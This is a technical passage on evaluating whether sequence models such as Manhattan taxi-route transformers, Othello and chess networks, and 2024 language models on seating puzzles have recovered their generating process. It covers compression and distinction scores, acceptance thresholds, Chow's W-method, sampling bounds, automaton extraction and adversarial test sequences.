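In the five-position walker, the sequence R R leads to position 3 and R leads to position 2. L L, S L L and L S L are the only continuations of up to three tokens that are legal from position 3 but first fail at their last token from position 2. R and R R L form an equal-state pair because both lead to position 2. The table gives the scores of four models, counting only continuations of up to three tokens.

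| Model | Recall, R R against R | Precision, R R against R | Compression, R against R R L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | undefined (empty boundary) | 1 |
| Tracks the position until it reads an S, then accepts everything | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the rules but never accepts R straight after L | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model with a recall of 1/3 gets only L L right. It accepts S L L and L S L after both sequences because it stops tracking the state correctly at the S.

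A model can easily get a perfect compression score without knowing anything about the line. Compression compares the model only with itself, so any model that ignores what it has read will pass, including one that accepts everything and one that accepts only S. If the tester draws two sequences of equal length, as Vafa and colleagues do for their taxi routes, a model that only counts steps will also pass, because it treats both sequences alike.

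The model that never accepts R immediately after L fails because it accepts R after R but not after R R L. If the tester swaps the two sequences, the model passes, because it accepts after R everything it accepts after R R L. Running each pair in both orders is therefore worthwhile.

The order of the two sequences also matters for distinction. Suppose a model wrongly treats R R as leading to position 4 and is otherwise correct. With R R first and R second, its precision and recall are both 1, because the same three continuations separate position 4 from position 2 as separate the true positions. With R first and R R second, the true boundary up to length three contains only R R R, which the model gets right, so its recall is still 1. But its precision is 0, because the model's own boundary consists of R R, S R R and R S R, which are all legal from both true positions.

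The distinction score never compares two sequences that lead to the same state. A model can therefore accept a slightly different set of continuations after every sequence and still pass, as long as the differences don't appear in the pairs and continuations the tester checks. The model that never accepts R straight after L passes when the tester pairs R R with R, but would score lower if the tester paired R R L with a sequence that leads to position 5. On the walker, perfect recall for every possible pair of sequences would be enough for recovery, because it would determine which tokens the model accepts after each sequence, but testers can only sample pairs, and they stop after a few tokens.

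### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran both scores on transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links between them, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths** between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 (2.9 million sequences, 120 million tokens).
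- **Noisy shortest paths**, which they computed after adding random delays to the streets, with 50 different sets of delays (31 million sequences, 1.7 billion tokens).
- **Random walks** of 3 to 100 steps from random intersections (91 million sequences, 4.7 billion tokens).

They trained a network with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion on each set, then kept whichever predicted held-out routes better. They kept the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets. For origins and destinations that weren't paired in training, between 96 and 99 per cent of the three chosen models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path.

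| Training routes | Legal next token | Probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The new tests sharply separate the three trained models, which the older tests hardly distinguish. Vafa and colleagues conclude from these results that none of the three has recovered the street map.

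For the two shortest-path models, the low scores are hard to interpret because even a perfect predictor of their training routes would rule out legal detours. Distinction recall counts all legal continuations of up to five tokens, and few of them belong to a shortest route. Vafa and colleagues also generated the test sequences by taking random walks backwards from the chosen intersection, and sequences like these are rare in shortest-path data.

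The untrained network's vocabulary includes a token for every intersection, so the network gives each token a probability of roughly 1/4,600, far below the threshold of 0.01. It therefore accepts no continuation of any sequence, and its empty boundary should give a compression score of 1 under the definition above. The reported score of 0 presumably comes from how the code handles a model with no continuations to sample, so it isn't evidence that compression alone would detect an uninformed model.

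The random-walk model is the interesting case because any legal walk could have occurred in its training data. It separates different states almost perfectly, yet it fails half the equal-state pairs. This gap is partly due to the distinction test being much easier. Two states drawn at random from 21 million nearly always have different intersections, and a few tokens are usually enough to tell two intersections apart, so a model that ignored the destination would score almost as well. A harder test would pair states that differ only in destination, or states with the same destination at neighbouring intersections that have the same exits.

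The compression test, by contrast, checks continuations to the end of each route. When Vafa and colleagues checked only one token after each pair, the random-walk model passed every time. With 30 continuations of about 60 tokens each, the test makes about 1,800 comparisons per pair, and a single failure is enough to fail the pair. If failures were independent, a model that failed on only one token in 2,600 would still fail half its pairs and score 0.50. The score depends on how many pairs have any disagreement, not on how much disagreement there is.

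The model may also have been undertrained. Vafa and colleagues went through the random walks only once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance hadn't levelled off by then and trained their networks for six passes. Ordinary next-token training then reached a compression score of 0.65, and their own method, NextLat, reached 0.71. NextLat also trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token, which pushes it to summarise the past in a form it can update. Compression measures something that route validity doesn't, since a method that trains on several future tokens jointly scored only 0.32 on compression, although 97.1 per cent of its routes were valid, against 97.0 per cent for ordinary training.

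### Redrawing the map from the routes

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes imply. They picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, sampled a route for each from the model, and fed the routes to a reconstruction algorithm. The algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds streets one turn at a time. If the real map has a street in the direction of the turn, the algorithm draws it. Otherwise, it adds a street to the intersection within half a mile from which the rest of the route works for longest. No intersection may have more than four streets leading out of it, and the algorithm abandons any route that would break this limit. It abandoned 1,987 of the 6,400 routes from the random-walk model.

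The resulting map looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west run east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

A model with a perfect map might produce something similar by making occasional random errors, so Vafa and colleagues ran a control. They took valid routes on the real map and randomly changed the label of a turn in 20 per cent of them, about the share of the transformer's routes that were invalid. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. They conclude that the transformer's errors are not random errors on top of a correct map.

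The control has the right number of errors, or possibly too many. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analysed the same random-walk model and found an illegal turn in only 8.5 per cent of such routes. The model reached the destination in 81 per cent, which means many of the invalid routes were invalid only because they never arrived.

But the control may have the wrong kind of error. After a mislabelled turn, the rest of the route still follows the real map from the real next intersection. The algorithm looks for the end point that makes the rest of the route work, so it can usually find that intersection and draws a short false street to it. A traveller with a perfect map who sometimes loses their place would instead make turns that are right for some other intersection, which could lead the algorithm to draw long, badly angled streets. A better control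 would simulate this traveller.

### A correct map and a failed pair

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk model does lose its place. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection, then identified the current intersection by finding the nearest average. At the best layer, this was right for 99.7 per cent of held-out positions. They also edited the activations, removing the direction for the current intersection and adding the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model's next move was the one that led from the new intersection to the destination, compared with 8 per cent when they used directions for random intersections.

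Streets were harder to find than intersections. For 76.6 per cent of streets, writing the starting intersection into the activations and feeding the model a turn increased the activation along the correct next intersection's direction more than along any other intersection's. The evidence is therefore stronger that the model represents its current location than that it represents where every street leads.

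They then looked at the equal-state pairs. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations after both sequences gave the correct shared intersection, and that includes the 94 pairs that failed. The failures seem to come later, as the model follows the continuations. To check this, they took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination further away:

| Moves to the destination | Compression | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
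|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.817 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.400 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

The model still had the correct intersection after both sequences in 419 of the 420 cases. A tester who picked nearby destinations would have concluded that the model gives equal states equal continuations, and one who picked distant destinations would have concluded the opposite.

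The researchers' explanation is that the network's directions for about 4,500 intersections overlap, because 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance in the space they share. Late in a long route that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and overlapping signals for other intersections can lead the network to treat an illegal turn as legal. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in the training data are both that late and that far away. When the researchers added the direction for the true intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. That supports the explanation but closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score, so either the correction is crude or there is another cause as well.

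The model's 0.50 is right if recovery means that the outputs match the process, because the model goes on to accept illegal turns. It is a false negative if recovery means that the network represents the state. Compression tests both whether the model puts two sequences in the same state and whether it can keep track of that state to the end of a long continuation, so a failed pair is misleading evidence that the network doesn't represent the state. Reporting the score for each continuation length would help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

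The compression score doesn't fall when the model accepts the same illegal turn after both sequences. The tester should therefore also check the continuations against the rules, which takes almost no extra work once they have been sampled.

### Othello games by experts and at random

Vafa and colleagues also scored the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games. The probe error in the table is for the nonlinear black/white probe at its best layer.

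| | Championship games | Random games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 112,000 | 20 million | none |
| Illegal top-ranked moves | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Probe error | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Vafa and colleagues write that the older tests make the two trained networks look similar. That seems too strong, since the championship network picks an illegal move about 500 times as often as the other. But a compression score of 0.00 is harder to overlook than the gap between 95 and 100 per cent legal moves.

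The random network had nearly 180 times as many training games as the expert one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of playing style from that of the amount of data. A network trained on 112,000 random games would have helped separate them. Random play may still teach the rules better than expert play does. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* points out that in chess, a model trained to predict skilled games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, because neither appears in those games. That would lower distinction recall even for a perfect predictor of expert play.

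The test pairs also favoured the network trained on random games. To find two sequences that lead to the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards reached in at least two of them. The resulting openings are typical of that network's training data and often unlike anything an expert would play.

With only 1,000 games, pairs that share a board must come mostly from the first few moves, so a network could match them by recognising reordered moves, a shortcut that Vafa, Chang and colleagues later guarded against. Such a network would still have to keep its predictions consistent through 30 complete games after each opening, which makes the score of 0.98 good evidence that the network treats reordered openings alike. The score is weaker evidence for boards later in the game.

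### Logic puzzles and language models from 2024

The last application tested large language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. The tokens of the process are statements such as "person A is in seat 1" or "person B is two seats away from person C". The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if it leaves at least one arrangement possible. Two different lists of statements can therefore lead to the same state.

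Vafa and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities from these models, so they gave a model each list in a pair separately, asked whether a further statement was possible, and let it reason step by step before answering. For compression, they tried five further statements on each pair, and a pair failed if the model's answers differed on any of them. For distinction, they reported only recall, because working out each model's own boundary would have taken too many queries. The scores are averages over 100 samples, and "puzzles solved" is the share of fully specified puzzles that the model got right.

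| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Vafa and colleagues write that no model's compression score is above 40 per cent, but they report a score of 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. The results cover models available in 2024, all of which have long been superseded, so they don't show how current models would do.

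GPT-4 solved every puzzle and still failed about four pairs in five. Vafa and colleagues take results like this as a sign that a model can solve such puzzles without a coherent picture of the possible arrangements. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same score. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 84 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to which list it has read. It gives the same answer to a question after both lists with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, so its answers match on all five statements with probability 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. A model that always answered "possible" would get a perfect compression score but a recall of 0.

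Comparing each list with a reworded copy of itself could separate the two explanations. If a model's answers conflict as often between a list and its copy as between two different lists, its low compression score comes from unreliable answers in general. If they conflict less often between a list and its copy, the particular statements that led to the state must be affecting the answers.

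## How far a finite set of continuations can be trusted

Vafa and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.50 for the random-walk taxi model. That score depends on how probable they required a token to be to count as accepted, and on how many continuations they checked. Without an assumption about how complicated the model is, no finite set of continuations can prove that it has recovered the generating process.

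### What counts as accepting a token

The taxi models were tested with three rules for accepting tokens: the probability threshold ε; top-*k*, which accepts the *k* highest-ranked tokens; and top-*p*, which accepts the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. These runs were smaller than the main experiment, with standard errors of up to 0.08.

| Rule | Random walks: compression | Random walks: distinction precision | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: distinction recall |
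|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| top 1 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| top 2 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| top 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| *p* = 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
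| *p* = 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| *p* = 0.999 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With the threshold ε at 10⁻⁶, the random-walk model has nearly perfect compression and a recall of 0.11. It accepts so many illegal turns that different states look alike, much as they do for the walker model that accepts everything. A tester who reported only compression could get almost any score by changing ε.

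The low compression at ε = 0.10 is probably an artifact of the threshold. Late in a walk, a turn away from the destination is legal but improbable. If the model gives such a turn a probability of 0.11 after one sequence and 0.09 after another, the pair fails the test, though the two predictions hardly differ. One remedy is to count a disagreement only if the probability is above, say, 0.01 after one sequence and below 0.001 after the other.

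Top-*k* is a poor rule here because the number of legal tokens varies from state to state. Even a perfect model of the five-position walker fails the test. With *k* = 2, the rule rejects one of the three legal tokens at position 3, and with *k* = 3, it accepts the illegal token L at position 1. Top-*p* with *p* = 0.9 accepts exactly the legal tokens at every position.

The tester should choose the threshold based on the process's own probabilities, before seeing any scores. On the walker, every legal token has a probability of at least 1/3, so any threshold between the model's small errors and 1/3 gives the same result. In random Othello games, each move in a position with 20 legal moves has a probability of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.10 would reject them all.

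As the threshold ε falls from 0.01 to 10⁻⁴, the random-walk model's recall stays at 0.97 or above, while its compression rises from 0.46 to 0.79. The conclusion that the model has not recovered the street map holds across this range, but the claim that it fails half the equal-state pairs depends a good deal on ε.

Testing another continuation can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so the compression score is an upper bound. If 1 per cent of the model's continuations would expose a disagreement, a test with 30 samples misses it 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰). For the shortest-path model, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 20 to 30 lowered compression from 0.14 to 0.12 to 0.10, which is within the noise.

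### Legal moves that skilled players avoid

Suppose the walker's training data come from someone who wants to reach position 5 and steps left only twice in a thousand moves. An ideal predictor gives L a probability of 0.002 wherever it is legal. With a threshold of 0.01, the tester marks L as refused everywhere. All three continuations of up to three tokens that separate position 3 from position 2 contain an L, so recall for that pair is 0, and a model that predicts its data perfectly fails the test. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raises recall to 1.

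That fix works only if the model has seen the rare moves, so it can't help with legal blunders that never occur in expert games. The shortest-path taxi model seems to have the same problem with detours. If its legal detours had merely fallen below the threshold ε, lowering ε far enough should have brought recall close to 1. But recall rose only from 0.16 to 0.29 as ε fell from 0.10 to 10⁻⁶, so the model's probabilities for legal detours and illegal turns presumably overlap. This is good evidence that the model lacks the full street map. A tester interested only in shortest paths should use continuations that the route-making procedure could produce.

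### Right moves with the wrong probabilities

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and accept a model whose probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model of the walker gives L a probability of 0.96 at positions 2, 3 and 4, and S and R 0.02 each, but is otherwise correct. With a threshold of 0.01, it accepts exactly the legal tokens after every sequence, so it meets the formal definition of recovery and gets perfect scores for compression and distinction. Yet walks sampled from it spend more than 99 per cent of their time at positions 1 and 2, compared with 38 per cent for the real walker.

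The ordinary loss would show that this model is wrong, since it loses about 1.5 nats at each of the three middle positions. A legality test should therefore never be used alone. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that compares a black box's whole distribution with that of a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition and scores a string by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the products. Hidden Markov models are a special case. The test draws strings from the black box and decides, up to a tolerance and with a stated confidence, whether their distribution is close to the automaton's. It measures closeness by twice the total variation distance, which is at most 2. For long walks, the left-drifting model's distance would be close to that maximum.

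### Moore's theorem

Even with a good threshold and the right probabilities on every tested string, the model may be wrong on the next one. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a black-box machine, some different machine would have produced the same outputs. The proof constructs a machine that matches the original on every tested string and then behaves differently.

On the walker, such a copy could follow the rules except that it treats L as legal after four S's in a row at position 1. It needs only four more states than the original, to count the S's. It will pass any test suite that doesn't include S S S S L or a longer string that exposes the same fault.

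In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis require an upper bound on the number of states in the tested machine, because without one a test of any length might miss the faulty part. The other usual conditions are easier for a sequence model to meet. Its weights stay fixed during the test, it reads the same tokens as the process, and it returns to its initial state whenever the tester begins a new sequence.

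### Chow's conclusive test

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed that a bound is also enough. His theorem compares two machines, one with *n* states and another with at most *m*, where *m* ≥ *n*. In his own application the known machine was a software design and the unknown one was the correct version. Here the known machine is the process and the unknown one is the sequence model, with its threshold. Each test string has three parts:

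1. **A route to a transition.** The set *P* contains, for every state and every token, a string that leads to the state and the same string with the token added.
2. **A middle segment.** The tester tries every possible string of 0 to *m* − *n* tokens.
3. **An identifying continuation.** The set *W* contains enough continuations to tell every pair of states of the known machine apart.

The method is usually called the W-method, after the last set. If the two machines respond the same way to every such string, they are equivalent.

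To see why, suppose that the model passes. Its responses to *W* then sort its states into at least *n* groups. If a group contains two different states, some longer continuation separates them, and each token added to the middle segment splits off at least one more group until every group contains a single state. With at most *m* states, *m* − *n* extra tokens are enough. Sequences with the same responses to these longer continuations must then lead to the same state of the model. Because *P* covers every transition, the states and transitions of the two machines match one for one.

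The walker has *n* = 6 states, counting the reject state. L L and R R are enough for *W* if the tester records the model's response to each token. *P* needs 14 strings: the empty one and one for each of the 13 legal moves. Once the model refuses a token, the whole string counts as refused, so nothing after an illegal token needs testing. If the model has no extra states, 14 × 2 = 28 strings are enough to determine whether it matches the walker. None of them has more than one S, so the copy that counts S's passes them all. A suite that allows four extra states includes S S S S L L, which detects the copy.

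Each extra state the tester allows multiplies the number of longest middle segments by the number of tokens. With three tokens and ten extra states (*m* − *n* = 10), there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 segments of length ten and 88,573 of length ten or less. The full suite has at most 2.5 million strings, which is still feasible for a small network. With 20 extra states, there are about 3.5 billion segments of the maximum length.

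Chow also explains why exercising every transition once, as programmers often do, isn't enough. This catches a wrong output but can miss a transition that leads to the wrong state, as when L leads from position 5 to 3 in a walker model. He tried his method with pencil and paper on designs for a graphics language, a process controller and a telephone switch. The controller had five states and four inputs and needed only 48 sequences, which revealed an error that exercising each transition once could have missed. In all three cases he assumed that *m* equals *n*, and he acknowledges that *m* has to come from human judgement.

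### No useful bound for a neural network

An engineer can reasonably guess *m* for software with a handful of states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a recurrent network as a deterministic but possibly infinite state machine. The network's state is a vector of real numbers. Even dividing each of 50 such numbers into two ranges gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

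A transformer is harder to verify with a finite set of continuations, because it might treat every sequence differently. If it reads at most 100 tokens from an alphabet of three, the number of sequences to test is finite but can be nearly 10⁴⁸. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a black-box check that must never wrongly approve a model needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

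One approach tries to get around this limitation by using the network's structure. It rewrites a one-layer transformer's attention as a recurrent computation with two running sums, then approximates the result by a weighted automaton with a chosen number of states. The running sums are real numbers, so the rewriting itself does not give a small *m*. The approximation needs a table of the network's outputs for every combination of a prefix and a suffix, each up to a fixed length. For three tokens and a maximum length of ten, that table has 7.8 billion entries. Anything proved about the automaton applies to the network only as far as the approximation holds.

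### What a clean random sample certifies

Without a bound on *m*, the tester can still limit how often the model fails. Choose a distribution over test sequences, draw *N* of them independently and check each one. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of that distribution, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of sequences, the probability of seeing no failures in $N$ independent sequences is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$, which is close to $3/N$ for large $N$. After 1,000 sequences without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million sequences without a failure.

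Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the same inequality to work out how much data will show every transition at least once. If there are *r* transitions and each appears in a sequence with probability at least $p_{\min}$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

sequences are enough, except with probability δ. For the walker's 13 legal moves, with $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and δ = 0.05, that is 56 walks.

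These guarantees cover only the distribution that the tester sampled. If the faulty walker allowed L at position 1 only after 30 S's in a row, instead of four, the error would appear in fewer than one in a hundred million walks of 100 tokens, so a test of a million walks would almost certainly miss it. The certificate would still be correct that the failure rate is below three in a million, but that bound would not apply to inputs from someone who types 30 S's on purpose.

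What the tester counts as one trial also matters. Tokens in the same sequence share a history, so 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens are not 100,000 independent trials. In the compression test, finding no disagreement in 1,000 pairs puts an upper limit on the share of pairs that would fail a check of 30 continuations. A much larger share could have disagreements that 30 samples would usually miss.

### Extracting an automaton by asking questions

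Weiss and colleagues took a more active approach, in which the tester builds an automaton from the network's own answers and uses it to decide what to ask next. Their networks were classifiers that accept or reject a finished string, so applying the method to a next-token model requires a threshold. The learning algorithm, Dana Angluin's L* (1987), works in rounds:

1. Ask the network about combinations of prefixes and suffixes, and record the answers in a table with one row per prefix.
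2. Treat prefixes with identical rows as one state. Extend the table until every prefix plus one token matches a row that is already there.
3. Propose the resulting automaton and ask whether it is equivalent to the network. If not, add the counterexample to the table and start again.

L* builds the same kind of table as the earlier one of walker positions against the continuations L, R, L L and R R. Its last step is the equivalence question, which nobody can answer exactly for a network. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the network's internal vectors into regions and following the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel. When one region corresponds to two different states of the automaton, some continuation separates those states. The network's output on that continuation shows either that the automaton is wrong, which gives a counterexample, or that the region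 is too coarse and must be split.

On seven small standard languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. It revealed more about networks that had seemed perfect, including one that had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In 1.6 seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. By the calculation above, 2,000 tests without an error imply a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent, but only on strings like those in the test set, whose negative examples were slightly altered valid addresses.

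Two other networks, trained to recognize balanced parentheses, also reached perfect training accuracy. The automata that the method extracted from one of them captured the language up to eight levels of nesting, and the extraction also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling reached only two levels and did not find this error.

A counterexample from this method always shows a real disagreement between the network and the automaton, because the network itself has classified the string. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Weiss and colleagues warn that the search can end without the two being equivalent. In one experiment, it ended with a two-state automaton that matched the network badly.

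### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no single vector that it updates from token to token, so it isn't obvious which states to divide into regions. According to Adriaensen and Maene, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts the automaton from that network. Any difference between the imitation and the transformer then affects the result. Adriaensen and Maene's own paper, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), works directly on the activations just before the unembedding and extracts Moore machines, which are automata that attach a label to each state.

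One study trained one-layer transformers on 32-token strings from seven small languages and tested them on 100-token strings. It recovered the exact target machine in all three runs for five of the languages, including two in which the tokens move a marker along a short line.

For Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of ones, the method extracted the correct automaton in two runs out of three. But over all three runs, the transformers were right for only about the first 17 tokens on average, and their accuracy on the last ten positions of the long strings was 46 per cent. The search presumably ended before it reached strings long enough to show the fault. An extracted automaton that equals the target can therefore be a false positive, so the tester should check it against the network on much longer strings than the search used.

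Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings in the language. As a result, for a language such as "all ones", the transformer did not learn to reject invalid strings. The extracted machine matched the transformer perfectly but lacked the language's reject state.

### Learning from valid examples alone

E. Mark Gold proved a general limit of this kind in 1967. His learner sees valid strings one after another and must eventually settle on the right language. No learner can do this for every language a finite automaton can recognise, because although the learner will eventually see a string that rules out a guess that is too narrow, a guess that is too broad fits every valid string.

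Cho and colleagues face this limit when they extract automata from the logs of language-model agents, which carry out tasks step by step with software tools. Their method treats all moments that follow the same action as one state. The automata replay held-out logs almost perfectly, but the researchers say they have not identified the process that generated the logs. The same method applied to enough walks would produce an automaton whose state depends only on the last token. It would replay every valid walk without error but would also accept S L at the start, because L often follows S elsewhere.

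Gold's theorem depends only on which strings occur, but a sequence model also learns from how often they occur. If L were legal at position 1 and chosen with probability 1/3, the chance of never seeing it in 100 visits would be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so its absence is strong evidence that it is illegal. This argument works only if every legal token has a reasonable minimum probability, which is true of random walks but not of expert games.

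## Testing on unusual, long and adversarial sequences

A model that has learned the wrong process may make no errors on a random sample and fail only on sequences unlike those in it. Testers can look for such failures by building sequences that the process allows but that were rare or absent in the training data. These sequences have to stay valid, because the process does not define what can follow an illegal token, so the model's predictions after one cannot be checked against it.

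| How the tester builds the sequence | Example on the five-position walker | Rival explanation it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Forced detours | The training walks head for position 5, and the tester inserts an L | The model knows the usual routes but not the line |
| Unfamiliar openings | The training walks all start with R R, and the tester starts with S R | The model recalls openings or relies on the step number |
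| Greater length | The training walks stop at 100 tokens, and the tester continues to 500 | The model relies on the step number, or on totals that stay small in training |
| Unseen states | The data include a second line with its own three tokens, on which no training walk reaches position 5 | The model stores a separate answer for each state |
| Adversarial search | An algorithm picks each legal token to bring the model closer to an error | The model's rule fails only on rare sequences |

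The usual score is again whether the model's top-ranked next token is legal. Unlike compression and distinction, this score needs no threshold, but it can't detect models whose only error is leaving out legal options, such as the walker model that always predicts S.

### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested their three taxi models with detours. They gave each model an origin and a destination and let it take its top-ranked turn at each step. With a fixed probability, they replaced that turn with a random legal one or, in the adversarial version, with the model's lowest-ranked legal turn. They kept the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

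| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
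| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path routes in the training data have about 38 turns on average. At a detour rate of 1 per cent, about a third of such routes contain a detour (1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32), and about a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes fail. Like the model's low distinction recall, this is evidence that the model did not recover the street map, but not necessarily that it failed to recover the process that made the training routes.

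The random-walk model's near-perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because random legal turns are ordinary in a random walk and these detours hardly expose the model to unfamiliar sequences. The same model often failed the compression test, which depends on every turn the model accepts, not only the top-ranked one. At a detour rate of 75 per cent, the routes probably become long and often stray far from the destination, where Beckmann and colleagues found the most illegal turns. This may explain the drop to 0.74.

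The Othello networks differed in a similar way. Without detours, both completed 100 per cent of their games legally. With random detours on 10 per cent of moves, the network trained on championship games completed 5 per cent legally, and the one trained on random games completed 97 per cent. If each network always plays its top-ranked move from the same starting board, it repeats the same game, so its score without detours may come from only one game.

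### An adversary that looks for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity) applies a stronger method to chess. The study trained 24 86-million-parameter transformers, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained high-quality games (500,000), games by the chess program Stockfish (8 million) and human games from the website Lichess (16 million). The first training method was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to give equal probability to every legal option. The other two repeated these methods but trained a board probe together with the model.

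On games they had not seen, the 12 models with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. To find out how much this meant, Balogh and Jelasity had each model play black against five strategies for white, which always made legal moves. The strongest looks one move ahead. After the moves $s$, it picks the legal move

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ legal after } s}\;\; \max_{b \text{ illegal after } sa} M(b \mid s a),$$

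where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reply $b$. In other words, white moves to the position in which some illegal reply is most probable. The other strategies were to play the move that the model ranked lowest (the adversarial detour of Vafa and colleagues), to maximise the error of a board probe, to play at random, and to play the legal move that the model ranked highest. Each strategy played 1,000 games against each model, starting from different ten-move openings in the model's training data. White succeeded if the model replied with an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

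The table gives the success rates against models trained by ordinary next-token prediction. In the last column, 60 random legal moves replaced the familiar opening.

| White's strategy | Random games, 500,000 | Random games, 2 million | Random games, 10 million | Lichess | Lichess, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for illegal replies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Random move | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
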